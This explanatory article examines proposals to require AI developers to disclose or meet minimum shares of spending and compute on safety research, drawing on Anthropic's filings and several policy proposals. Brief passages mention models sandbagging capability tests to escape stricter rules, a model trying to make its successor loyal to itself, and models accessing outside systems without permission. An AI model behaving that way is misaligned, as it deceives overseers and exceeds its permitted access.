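# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety resources and minimum safety spending

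## What does it mean to disclose or mandate safety resources?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Writers on AI policy call these companies frontier developers, though each law that applies to them sets its own threshold for who qualifies. A frontier developer's safety resources are the money, computing power and staff time it uses to make its models less likely to cause harm.

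A disclosure rule would require an AI developer to report what it devotes to safety, while a spending mandate would require it to devote at least a set share of its resources. For example, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to set aside a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets for safety. What either rule would involve depends on what companies buy for safety.

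### What a frontier developer pays for

To train a model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit enormous amounts of data. The trained model uses chips again each time it answers a request, a process called inference. Inference for paying customers or other outside users is called external inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, which a company can measure in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars.

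The final training run of a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's R&D compute spending. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Final runs also made up a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, roughly 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

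All this experimenting is expensive because it requires both researchers and chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that there is nothing worth running on the compute unless researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them. Much safety research also relies on experiments on models, so a safety team with money for salaries but not for chips would get little done.

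Compute is the largest cost for AI developers whose accounts are public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* put compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion of the $12.65 billion that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent on operations in 2025. Epoch AI calculated from the stock-market documents of MiniMax and Z.ai that compute made up 57 and 62 percent of their expenses in parts of 2025, compared with 15 and 23 percent for staff.

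How a developer divides its compute matters as much as the total. A company files a registration statement with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's covers the first half of 2026, when the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, at most an estimated $640 million to free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

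These uses compete for the same machines. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak customer demand to reduce its costs, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported from an unnamed source. An economist's model of the problem, set out by Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from an identity:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute used for capability research (work meant to make models more capable), s is the share used for safety research, and i is the share used to serve customers. The supply of chips is fixed at any given moment, so an extra percentage point for s has to come out of x or i.

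### The main kinds of safety work

Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its outputs. Bengio and colleagues observe that without it, developers can only test large models by trial and error. In testing for dangerous capabilities, staff or outside specialists try to get a model to do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, to learn whether it can. Safeguards on deployed models are filters and monitoring systems that block or flag harmful use. Security work protects the model weights and the company's systems from theft and tampering.

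These activities use different mixes of resources. A filter that screens every request uses compute for as long as the product is on sale, while much of the spending on security goes to salaries. Anthropic published an estimate of the compute it gives to safety, but warned that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rule that counted only chip-hours would miss part of the work, and would miss more at a company whose safety effort relied mainly on people. Developers and critics also disagree about what counts as safety work, especially when the same research makes a model both safer and more capable.

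### The safety share and its base

Proposals usually express safety resources as a fraction. If S stands for the resources a developer gives to safety over some period and B for a stated base over the same period, then

safety share = S / B

The choice of B changes the answer greatly. For example, a hypothetical developer might have annual revenue of $12 billion. It spends $5 billion on compute, half for R&D and half for serving customers, and $0.5 billion on research staff, so its R&D budget is $3 billion. It spends $300 million of that budget on safety.

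| Base (B) | Size of base | Safety share (S / B) | S needed for a one-third share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D budget | $3 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| Total compute | $5 billion | 6% | $1.67 billion |
| Revenue | $12 billion | 2.5% | $4 billion |

The same $300 million is 10, 6 or 2.5 percent, depending on the base. A minimum of one-third of R&D spending would more than triple the safety budget, and a minimum of one-third of revenue would exceed the company's entire R&D budget. "A third for safety" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified base.

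The bases for measuring a company's safety share also grow at different speeds. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, while its compute bill rose slightly less than fourfold. Compute costs fell from 201 to 55 percent of revenue, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* noted. With that growth, a company would have had to increase safety spending fourteenfold to keep it at a constant share of revenue, but slightly less than fourfold to keep it at a constant share of compute costs.

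A safety commitment can also be a percentage of a fixed base. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. Compute it acquired later didn't count toward the base. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months. At that rate, 20 percent of today's compute would be 1.25 percent of the total in two years. A rule requiring 5 percent of whatever compute the developer currently has would instead provide twice as much after six months, with no change to the rule.

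The choice of unit and period also matters, though less. Epoch AI cautions that equal spending can yield fewer arithmetic operations in experiments than in a final training run, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments due to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Safety research made up mostly of small experiments would then look smaller in operations than in dollars. Anthropic's estimate covered one week of July 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, it was about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research, and about 12 percent within the narrower category of research carried out by AI itself. A company could honestly report either percentage.

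### Why outsiders want the figure

A company can say that it takes safety seriously at almost no expense, so a careless developer can say it as easily as a careful one. Compute used for safety is harder to fake, because the company can't sell those chip-hours or use them to improve its next model.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer can give up a lot when it moves chips to safety. The company told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than compute, and in the first half of 2026 it earned nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. That is an average, and the next dollar of compute might well earn less. Still, Gan infers from the same filing that Anthropic holds back compute for research that it could sell, which suggests that it values research compute even more than the lost sales.

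Safety spending is weaker evidence of commitment when the work pays for itself. A developer that trains its model to follow instructions more reliably gets a better product as well as a safer one, and it would probably have done the work anyway. A high safety share made up of such projects would be little evidence of what the company is willing to sacrifice for safety.

Outsiders currently have to judge AI companies' safety resources mostly from descriptions rather than figures. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, but gave no figure for safety research spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the public version that the company was playing down to investors its willingness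 to bear real costs for safety. A reliable spending figure would give investors, regulators and the public the same information, without their having to interpret a document's tone.

Some of the demand for disclosure comes from inside the industry. Anthropic argued in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public needs more information as governments and companies consider slowing AI development, and it proposed measuring three things, including the allocation of compute. It also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Compute is easier to check than most inputs because chips are physical and countable, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, since the two can look alike from outside.

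### Disclosure duties, adequacy duties and spending minimums

Lawmakers have three tools for dealing with safety resources, and public discussion often runs them together.

A disclosure duty requires a developer to report the resources it devotes to safety, however small they are. The invented company above would have to separate its safety spending from its other spending and file or publish the total, which is $300 million, or 10 percent of its R&D budget. It would comply just as fully if it truthfully reported 1 percent or zero. It would breach the duty by filing late, omitting a required item or giving a false number. Any pressure to spend more would have to come from people who read the report, such as customers, employees, investors or legislators.

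Even this modest duty would require new bookkeeping. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (registration statement, quoted by Gan), and its estimate for the July week relied on best-effort labels. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fuller system. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses and publish a summary. The entry for each workload would record the chip-hours and whether the job was R&D, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. Dean and Larsen want to know whether companies are slowing down, so they separate capability work from all other work. Calculating a safety share would also require separating safety work from the rest.

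An adequacy duty requires a developer to provide "appropriate" or "sufficient" safety resources without specifying an amount. The developer must judge what risks its models pose, decide what staff and compute are needed to address them, and be ready to defend that decision. Unlike a fixed percentage, this duty can vary with the risk, since a model that is good at hacking needs more protection than one that is not. A breach is hard to prove because a regulator would have to show that, say, $300 million was too little for a particular developer's models, and there is no agreed measure of how much risk a given amount of safety work removes. Gross failures, such as a developer with valuable model weights and no security staff, would be fairly easy to establish. Closer cases would probably become disputes between experts.

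A spending minimum sets a level m and requires that S / B never fall below it. Here a breach is a matter of subtraction. With m at one-third of the R&D budget, the invented developer owes $1 billion, has spent $300 million and is $700 million short, whether or not its models are dangerous. (The regulator still has to accept that the $300 million was safety spending.)

The company could close such a gap in several ways. Gan assumes a starting allocation of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for serving customers. Safety is then 5 parts in 55 of R&D compute, or about 9 percent. To reach one-third, the company could move compute from capability research to safety until safety had 18.3 percent of the total and capability research had 36.7 percent. It could also leave capability research alone and raise safety to 25 percent by cutting the share for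 customers from 45 percent to 25 percent. Or it could leave safety at 5 percent and move 40 percentage points from capability research to serving customers, since safety would then be 5 of the 15 points left in R&D.

That last route satisfies the minimum without any additional safety work. It would slow capability research sharply, which Dean and Larsen would count as a gain, but it would not help a legislature that wanted more safety research. Setting the minimum as a share of total compute prevents this, because moving chips between the other two uses doesn't change the safety share.

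A law can combine these tools, and a spending minimum cannot work without some disclosure, at least to the regulator. But a company that complies with one requirement may not comply with another. If the hypothetical developer files an honest report, it satisfies a disclosure duty but still breaches a one-third minimum. Whether it meets an adequacy duty depends on what its models can do. A rival that put 40 percent of its R&D budget into ineffective safety research would meet the minimum but might still have inadequate safeguards. Companies can also make safety commitments that use none of the three tools. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies volunteered to monitor their models, submit their controls to independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety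 research.

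## What minimum shares for safety have been proposed?

The best-known proposal is that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, proposed this in October 2023. A revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, repeated the proposal in *Science* in May 2024. The 24 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman.

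The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a much more detailed plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. It suggested that the US government set minimum shares of a developer's compute for serving customers and for safety research.

### The one-third call

The 2023 version addresses "major tech companies" and the public bodies that pay for research. It wants "at least one-third" of what they spend on AI R&D to go to "safety and ethical use", an amount it describes as "comparable" to what they spend on capabilities. Each of these phrases can be read in several ways.

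Companies and public funders spend their AI budgets on very different things. A public funder, such as a national science agency, mostly pays for research at universities, and a government can direct a third of its AI grants to safety by changing its own funding rules. A large technology company may count search, advertising and translation as AI research, as well as frontier models, so a third of its AI research budget could be far more than a third of its spending on frontier models. The proposal also doesn't define "major" companies, so it is unclear whether it would cover a small company that trained a very capable model.

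"Safety and ethical use" is broader than safety alone. Bengio and colleagues point out that algorithms already spread misinformation and discriminate against people. They argue that society should address these harms and future dangers together, because the same measures often help with both. A company could therefore count work on biased loan decisions toward its third, as well as work on preventing models from escaping human control. It could reach the third while doing very little about catastrophic risks.

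The comparison with capability funding doesn't quite match the fraction. Suppose that all R&D is either safety work or capability work, and that r is the ratio of safety spending to capability spending. Then

safety share = r / (1 + r)

Equal spending on safety and capability (r = 1) gives a safety share of one-half. A share of one-third means spending one dollar on safety for every two on capability (r = 1/2). The authors may have used "comparable" loosely, or they may have assumed that another third of the budget goes to other work, such as adapting models for particular products. "At least" allows equal spending but doesn't require it.

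The paper calls for a change of priorities and does not draft a legal requirement. It doesn't define an R&D budget or specify the period for measuring it, who would check the figures, or what would happen to a company that fell short. Its requests for legislation are in a separate part on governance, which says regulators should require developers to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the authors also wanted governments to "mandate" that companies are liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

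A policy supplement to the 2023 paper contained more requests to governments. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023) mentions licences for AI systems, a registry, whistleblower protections, and powers for regulators to audit developers and pause development, none of which is a spending rule.

The paper also doesn't explain why the figure should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The 2023 version introduces it only with the words "Given the stakes". The 2024 version cites one source for the figure, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. It surveys research problems and does not calculate how much money they need. The 2023 version cited it one sentence later, in support of the problems themselves.

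The nearest thing to numerical support for the one-third minimum is an estimate, added in 2024, that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. The sources cited for it are a study by Toner and Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and an online almanac of safety research from the Emerging Technology Observatory. If safety's share of spending matched its share of publications, reaching one-third would require an 11- to 33-fold increase.

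But publications are a poor measure of spending. A paper that needed thousands of chips counts the same as one that needed a laptop, and companies keep much of their research private. The estimate also covers the whole field, including universities, so it is weak evidence of what any one company spends. It does suggest that the field gives safety little attention, but that would support a call for 10 or 50 percent just as well as a call for a third.

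The 2024 version changed the wording of the call only slightly. It kept the fraction, the two groups addressed and the comparison with capability funding, but added that the money should go to the research challenges listed in the paper as well as to safety and ethical use in general. The challenges include overseeing models that can exploit weaknesses in human supervision, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, and detecting dangerous abilities before release. With the longer wording, companies have a better idea of what to fund, but still no rule for counting a project that serves several purposes.

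"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (2024) also suggested that governments could offer prizes or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that nobody has yet developed, in addition to research grants. These would pay for results, whereas a spending minimum requires money to be spent whether or not the work succeeds.

### The one-to-one ratio and the International Dialogues

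*Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for an even higher figure, a ratio as high as one to one, but gives no source.

Hinton had said something close to it in June 2023. According to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*, he wanted developers to put a lot of work into understanding how AI might try to take control. He then suggested that the government "could maybe encourage" big companies to put "comparable resources" into that work. He said that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better and one was trying to work out how to stop it from taking over, and that "maybe you want to be more balanced". The organiser of the conference where he spoke reported the remarks in nearly the same words in Web Summit's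 *Artificial intelligence is here. Are you ready for it?*

"Comparable resources" could well mean equal spending, but Hinton was speaking off the cuff and suggested encouragement rather than a legal minimum. His 99-to-1 comparison was about people, not money, and he didn't present it as a survey of the industry.

The evidence for attributing the ratio to Bengio is weaker. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should invest on the scale of the space programme or nuclear technologies, but he named no ratio between safety and capability spending.

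Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, made a firmer version of the one-third call. In a joint statement published at the end of October 2023, after their first meeting near Oxford that month, they called on leading developers to make "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D" to safety (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). They also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

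This version is narrower than the one Bengio and colleagues had published a week earlier. The signatories addressed leading AI developers instead of major technology companies and left out "ethical use". A company would find it harder to argue that work on biased loan decisions counts toward this commitment.

The Chinese text is more precise than the English. It refers to R&D funds, whereas the English phrase "one third of their AI R&D" could also mean a third of the staff or the compute. It also specifies safety research, which would probably exclude routine costs such as filtering customers' requests.

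A spending commitment is still a company's promise, and the signatories didn't ask governments to enforce it. They did ask for mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits of frontier developers, and a requirement that developers share their risk assessments with the authorities. In both documents from October 2023, the scientists wanted laws that would give governments more information but left the level of safety spending to the companies.

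The second document adds little evidence that a third is the right figure. Six of its 19 signatories, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, also co-wrote the earlier paper. Hinton did not sign it. The document does show that the figure had some support in China. Its Chinese signatories included HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, but their signatures did not commit any Chinese company to spending the money.

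### The AI Futures Project's compute minimums

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this development. The AI Futures Project responded the following week with proposals that the US could adopt on its own. It called them tentative and said it had spent less than a week on them.

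The AI Futures Project mainly aims to slow down the most dangerous capability research, whereas Bengio and colleagues mainly wanted more safety research. Slowing capability research frees up chips, which the group said companies should use to sell access to existing models and study how to make AI safer.

The simplest measure it considers is a temporary pause, during which a company would have to use all its compute for external inference. With no chips left for training, the company couldn't produce a more capable frontier model. But its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and it might prepare training data to use as soon as the pause ended.

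To let research resume, the government would replace the pause with two minimums. A developer would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that it makes public. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research and all other uses. The AI Futures Project notes that the inference minimum could slow frontier AI development on its own, as could a high enough safety minimum. The group recommends both as a balance between feasibility and safety.

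Meeting these percentages would be a large change for a company like Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, at most about a third of its spending on compute and infrastructure went to serving outside users, including those who didn't pay. A 70 percent minimum would roughly double that share. Anthropic has told investors that it has more demand than its compute can meet, so it might find customers for the extra capacity, but a company with weaker sales might have to cut its prices or give access away.

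A company could also use its customers to get around the inference minimum. It could sell model access to an outside firm that generates training data, then buy that data. The compute would count as serving a customer even though it helped train the company's next model. The company might also train on its records of how ordinary customers use its models. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on any data they keep from external inference.

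The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at around 5 percent, much lower than 25 percent. It wants the initial minimum to be low enough that companies could effectively spend all of it on capability research without doing serious harm. The government would then adjust the rules until the work produced progress on safety without too much progress on capabilities, and only then raise the minimum.

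The group recommends a trial of a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly because nobody has worked out the details of the publication rule. The trial could begin immediately. The group is confident about aggressive slowing only from about the time that AI fully automates software engineering, which it defines as the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive measures would be worthwhile today.

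The proposals differ in how much they would require of the hypothetical developer, which has $5 billion of annual compute and a $3 billion R&D budget and currently spends $300 million on safety.

| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One-third of the R&D budget | $1 billion |
| One-to-one ratio | Half of the R&D budget | $1.5 billion |
| AI Futures Project, at the start | 5% of total compute | $250 million |
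| AI Futures Project, later | 25% of total compute | $1.25 billion |

The AI Futures Project would at first require only a quarter as much for safety as the one-third call. Its later minimum for safety is close to the one-third figure, but its proposal would leave far less for capability research. Under a one-third minimum, the developer could still spend $2 billion on capability research, compared with $2.7 billion now. Under minimums of 70 percent for inference and 25 percent for safety, it would have $250 million of compute for capability research, compared with at least $2.2 billion now. Most of the difference comes from the inference minimum, which cuts R&D compute from $2.5 billion to $1.5 billion before the developer divides it between safety and capability.

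The compute figures also exclude salaries, so a company that hired 200 more safety researchers would move closer to spending a third of its R&D budget on safety but no closer to the AI Futures Project's 25 percent of compute.

### Publishing research instead of classifying it

Any safety minimum gives a company a reason to describe capability research as safety research. A regulator would struggle to detect this, since the company knows far more about its own projects and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. The group therefore proposes a test inspired by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Auditors would check whether the company had published the research, which is much easier than determining its purpose.

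By default, the company would publish the results and code of every job it ran on its safety compute. It could withhold some kinds of code that independent auditors had approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to keep anything else secret would have to ask the auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would have full access to the original records and would be instructed to make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities.

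The AI Futures Project concludes that companies would have little reason to use safety compute for capability research if they had to publish the results. For example, a company might spend $10 million of chip time to find a training method that saves it $30 million a year. Keeping the method secret would also give it an advantage over its rivals, but if it has to publish the method, its rivals get the same savings without paying for the research.

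This argument is weaker when the minimum is compulsory. The company has to use the compute for some kind of published research, so it can't save the $10 million by cancelling the experiment and must choose between publishing a capability result and a safety result. The capability result would still save it $30 million a year, even if its rivals saved just as much, while a safety result might save it nothing. The temptation to choose the capability result would be greatest when a new method worked best with the company's own architecture, which it could keep secret.

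Publication would still help, because outside researchers could see what the company had done with the compute. If its "safety" papers were mostly about training models more cheaply, the government would find out and could change the rules. The AI Futures Project also relies on publication to make flagrant violations easy to spot.

It doesn't treat the separation as perfect. Its model of the effect of the 70 and 25 percent minimums assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute spent directly on capability research. That would double the 5 percent that the rule openly allows. The leakage figure wasn't measured, so the real amount could be much larger or smaller.

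Having to publish can also weaken the safety research itself. Suppose a team wants to know whether its monitoring system would catch the company's newest model sabotaging a piece of software. The best test would use that model and the code the company actually runs. But if the team has to publish its code, the company may give the team an older model or a simplified copy of the system. The team would then learn less about the model that poses the greatest danger.

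More exceptions would make the research more relevant, but they would also let the company hide more capability research. The auditors would have to decide which secrets a safety experiment needed, and the publication rule was supposed to spare them a similar judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this trade-off and says it is unsure which version of the rule would be best.

Competitors abroad can read published research without having to publish their own, so the AI Futures Project limits the rule to safety research when the US acts alone. Its plan for an international agreement would make all AI research public. The group also points out that the difference matters less if Chinese companies are likely to steal the secrets anyway.

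A company could avoid publishing its own research by donating the compute to outside AI safety nonprofits. People with no stake in the company's products would then choose the experiments. But these researchers would need access to the company's latest models to study the most urgent risks, and donated compute wouldn't provide that. Someone would also have to decide which nonprofits qualify, or a company could donate to an organisation that did capability research on its behalf. The AI Futures Project proposes no criteria for this.

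It describes an alternative without publication as competitive with its main proposal. A company would keep its safety research private, and independent auditors would verify that it used the compute for safety. They would also estimate how much the company could gain by applying any capability insights to its frontier models, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly. Researchers could work with the company's real systems, which would remove the problem of relevance. But the auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capability research and predict how valuable an unfinished idea might become.

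### Doubts about constant percentages

The AI Futures Project does not think constant percentages are the best way to control the pace of AI in the long run. It argues that they would slow progress most while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less useful.

Suppose a cut in research compute makes every stage of progress take three times as long. An early stage that would have taken a year now takes three, so society gains two years. Later, when AI does most of the research, a comparable advance might take only a month at full speed, so the same cut gains only two months. The group would prefer more of the extra time to come at the later stage, because moving too fast is riskier then and more capable AIs could help with safety research.

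A minimum share of compute for safety also doesn't determine how a company responds when something goes wrong. If a company discovers that one of its models has been trying to make the next model loyal to itself, it should stop using that model until it has a solution, but it could meet every required percentage and still go on using it.

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on risk to a minimum percentage for safety. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the government might require the risk to stay below, for example, a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company could meet the limit by monitoring its models more closely or using safer but less efficient methods. Choosing a safer method would not count toward a required percentage, even if it prevented a disaster.

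There are good reasons to start with percentages anyway. Risk estimates depend on the judgement of assessors, and companies would press the assessors for favourable results. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute minimum applies to every frontier company equally, and violations are easier to prove. The AI Futures Project also worries that a limit on near-term risk would give companies little reason to pay for long-term safety research, which a safety minimum supports directly.

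The percentages could also change over time. The group recommends that the government measure the capabilities of frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, and adjust the minimums in response. A company might then deliberately make its models perform badly on the tests to avoid stricter rules. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether it had been performing below its abilities.

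### Moving resources only after a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, also responded to the employees' letter in August 2026, but proposed making the transfer of resources conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff away from the dangerous research. It could use them instead to serve customers and develop new applications, to make AI models safer, or to strengthen society's defences, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

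The argument for waiting is that little is known about the effects of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress accepts that AI is taking over more of the work at frontier companies, but finds only limited evidence that this has sped up AI progress overall. A threshold might make it easier for people with different expectations to agree, because those who doubt that AI capabilities will explode would also doubt that companies would ever have to move their resources.

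A permanent safety minimum imposes a burden from the first day. The Institute for Progress wants near-term policies to impose little burden, or to have clear other benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous. A 25 percent minimum that applied immediately would be hard to justify by that standard. A 5 percent minimum might be easier to defend, since it would disrupt companies less and the published research might be useful anyway.

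The Institute for Progress doesn't say what share should go to safety once a company passes a threshold, and leaves that question to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Department of Commerce's centre for AI expertise and testing. CAISI would write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. It would also plan how to reassign researchers and chips while keeping the companies commercially viable. The institute says it isn't asking the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines.

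The main difficulty is that if AI research sped up suddenly, a company might pass a threshold before the government noticed. It would then need safety projects that could absorb a large amount of compute at short notice, which a company with a small safety team might not have. The AI Futures Project's early trial would help, because companies and auditors would already have practised with a small minimum. But companies would have to meet that minimum even if the dangerous moment never came.

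The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among uses such as training, other research and commercial inference, but it doesn't recommend a law requiring this. It would legally require them to disclose only information about risk management, such as reports of dangerous incidents. Its example compute breakdown has no separate category for safety research, so a company could publish every figure in it without revealing the share that goes to safety.

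### Bills, levies and pooled funds

None of these proposals is a bill. The Institute for Progress discusses three federal bills relevant to the automation of AI research, and the provisions it describes concern information rather than spending. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The act goes well beyond disclosure, and the institute doesn't discuss all of it. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require reports on internal models that can greatly speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 would protect employees who disclose dangers.

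A government could tax AI companies and pay for safety research itself, instead of telling them how much to spend on it. A levy of 1 percent of revenue would raise $120 million a year from the hypothetical developer, which has revenue of $12 billion. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among possible tools for pacing AI, but suggests no rate. Bengio and colleagues want more public money for safety research, as do the signatories of the International Dialogues statement, but neither group proposes a special tax on AI companies to raise it.

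A levy would make it harder for companies to pass off capability research as safety research, because an independent body would choose what to fund. That body could also pool contributions from several companies to pay for experiments too expensive for a single university or nonprofit. But a levy alone wouldn't give outside researchers access to the newest models. A company could also pay the levy and then cut its own safety team's budget by the same amount, unless a separate rule prevented it.

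In the AI Futures Project's plan, the option closest to a pooled fund is donating compute, though the plan doesn't propose a common body to collect and distribute the chips. The Institute for Progress instead suggests letting CAISI sign contracts with frontier companies to support important safety and security work, including subsidies for the compute that their alignment teams use. Taxpayers would bear part of the cost, and CAISI would have to make sure that the subsidies paid for research the companies wouldn't have done anyway.

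## How much do frontier developers spend on safety now?

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer to have published a recent estimate of its safety share. It put safety work at about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026, far below the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had in 2023 to a safety team, but people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that it never got close to that amount. Outsiders can judge safety spending at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI only from indirect signs, such as the size of safety teams.

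### Anthropic's sample week

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic measured the share of its AI R&D compute that went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. The R&D total excludes the chips that serve customers, and the measure does not count salaries.

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment research, interpretability research and evaluations as examples of safety work. These examples leave it unclear whether some potentially large items count. Filters that screen customers' requests, for instance, run as part of the service, so they probably don't appear in either the safety compute or the R&D total.

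Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when the work advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. How much this lowers the safety share depends on how much research is evenly mixed. If such research used 4 percent of R&D compute, counting it as safety would raise the share from 6 to 10 percent. The share could fall under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, which would count work as capability research if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it mainly benefited safety.

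The second figure, about 12 percent, covers only research that AI carries out itself, although Anthropic says that Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the research it measured. If this AI-driven research is part of the total in the first figure, the two percentages together give some information about the remaining research. Let a be the fraction of R&D compute that goes to AI-driven research, and z the safety share of the rest. Then

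0.12a + z(1 − a) = 0.06

Since z can't be negative, AI-driven research used at most about half of R&D compute that week. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining research was 4 percent. Either way, safety got a smaller share where people did more of the work. This may be because people still launch the largest training runs, which use a lot of compute and count as capability work.

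Readers can easily lose track of what each percentage is measured against. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. A reader could take this to mean that up to 12 percent of all the company's chips are used to monitor its AI agents.

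Anthropic reported on monitoring separately. An automated monitor checks every action by agents on its main internal platform before they carry it out. A second system reviews their completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 go to human reviewers, according to Mint. These figures measure the amount of checking, not its cost.

Safety's share of compute in a single week can also be unusual. Suppose a developer normally uses 100 units of compute for R&D, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to a large training run. When the run ends, the company uses those 40 units to serve customers until it is ready to start the next one. Safety's share of R&D compute rises from 6 percent to 10 percent (6 of 60 units), although the safety researchers have no more chips than before.

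Anthropic has had such interruptions. The Indian Express reported, citing the public prospectus, that the company delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft. Anthropic also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models accessed outside systems without permission. Delaying a training run would tend to raise the safety share, and pausing safety tests would tend to lower it.

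Anthropic intends to publish its measurements regularly, so later figures may show whether the July week was typical. It expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. The estimate is good evidence that safety research used a small part of Anthropic's R&D compute in mid-July, but much weaker evidence about the whole year, and it can't be extended to other developers.

### What Anthropic told investors

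A share prospectus would be a better place than a blog post to disclose safety spending, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Dean and Larsen recommend moving compute disclosures into financial reports or a similar channel for this reason. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus of June 2026 gave no figure for safety spending, though it devoted about 80 of its 261 pages of main text to risk factors and described the returns on safety investments as unclear.

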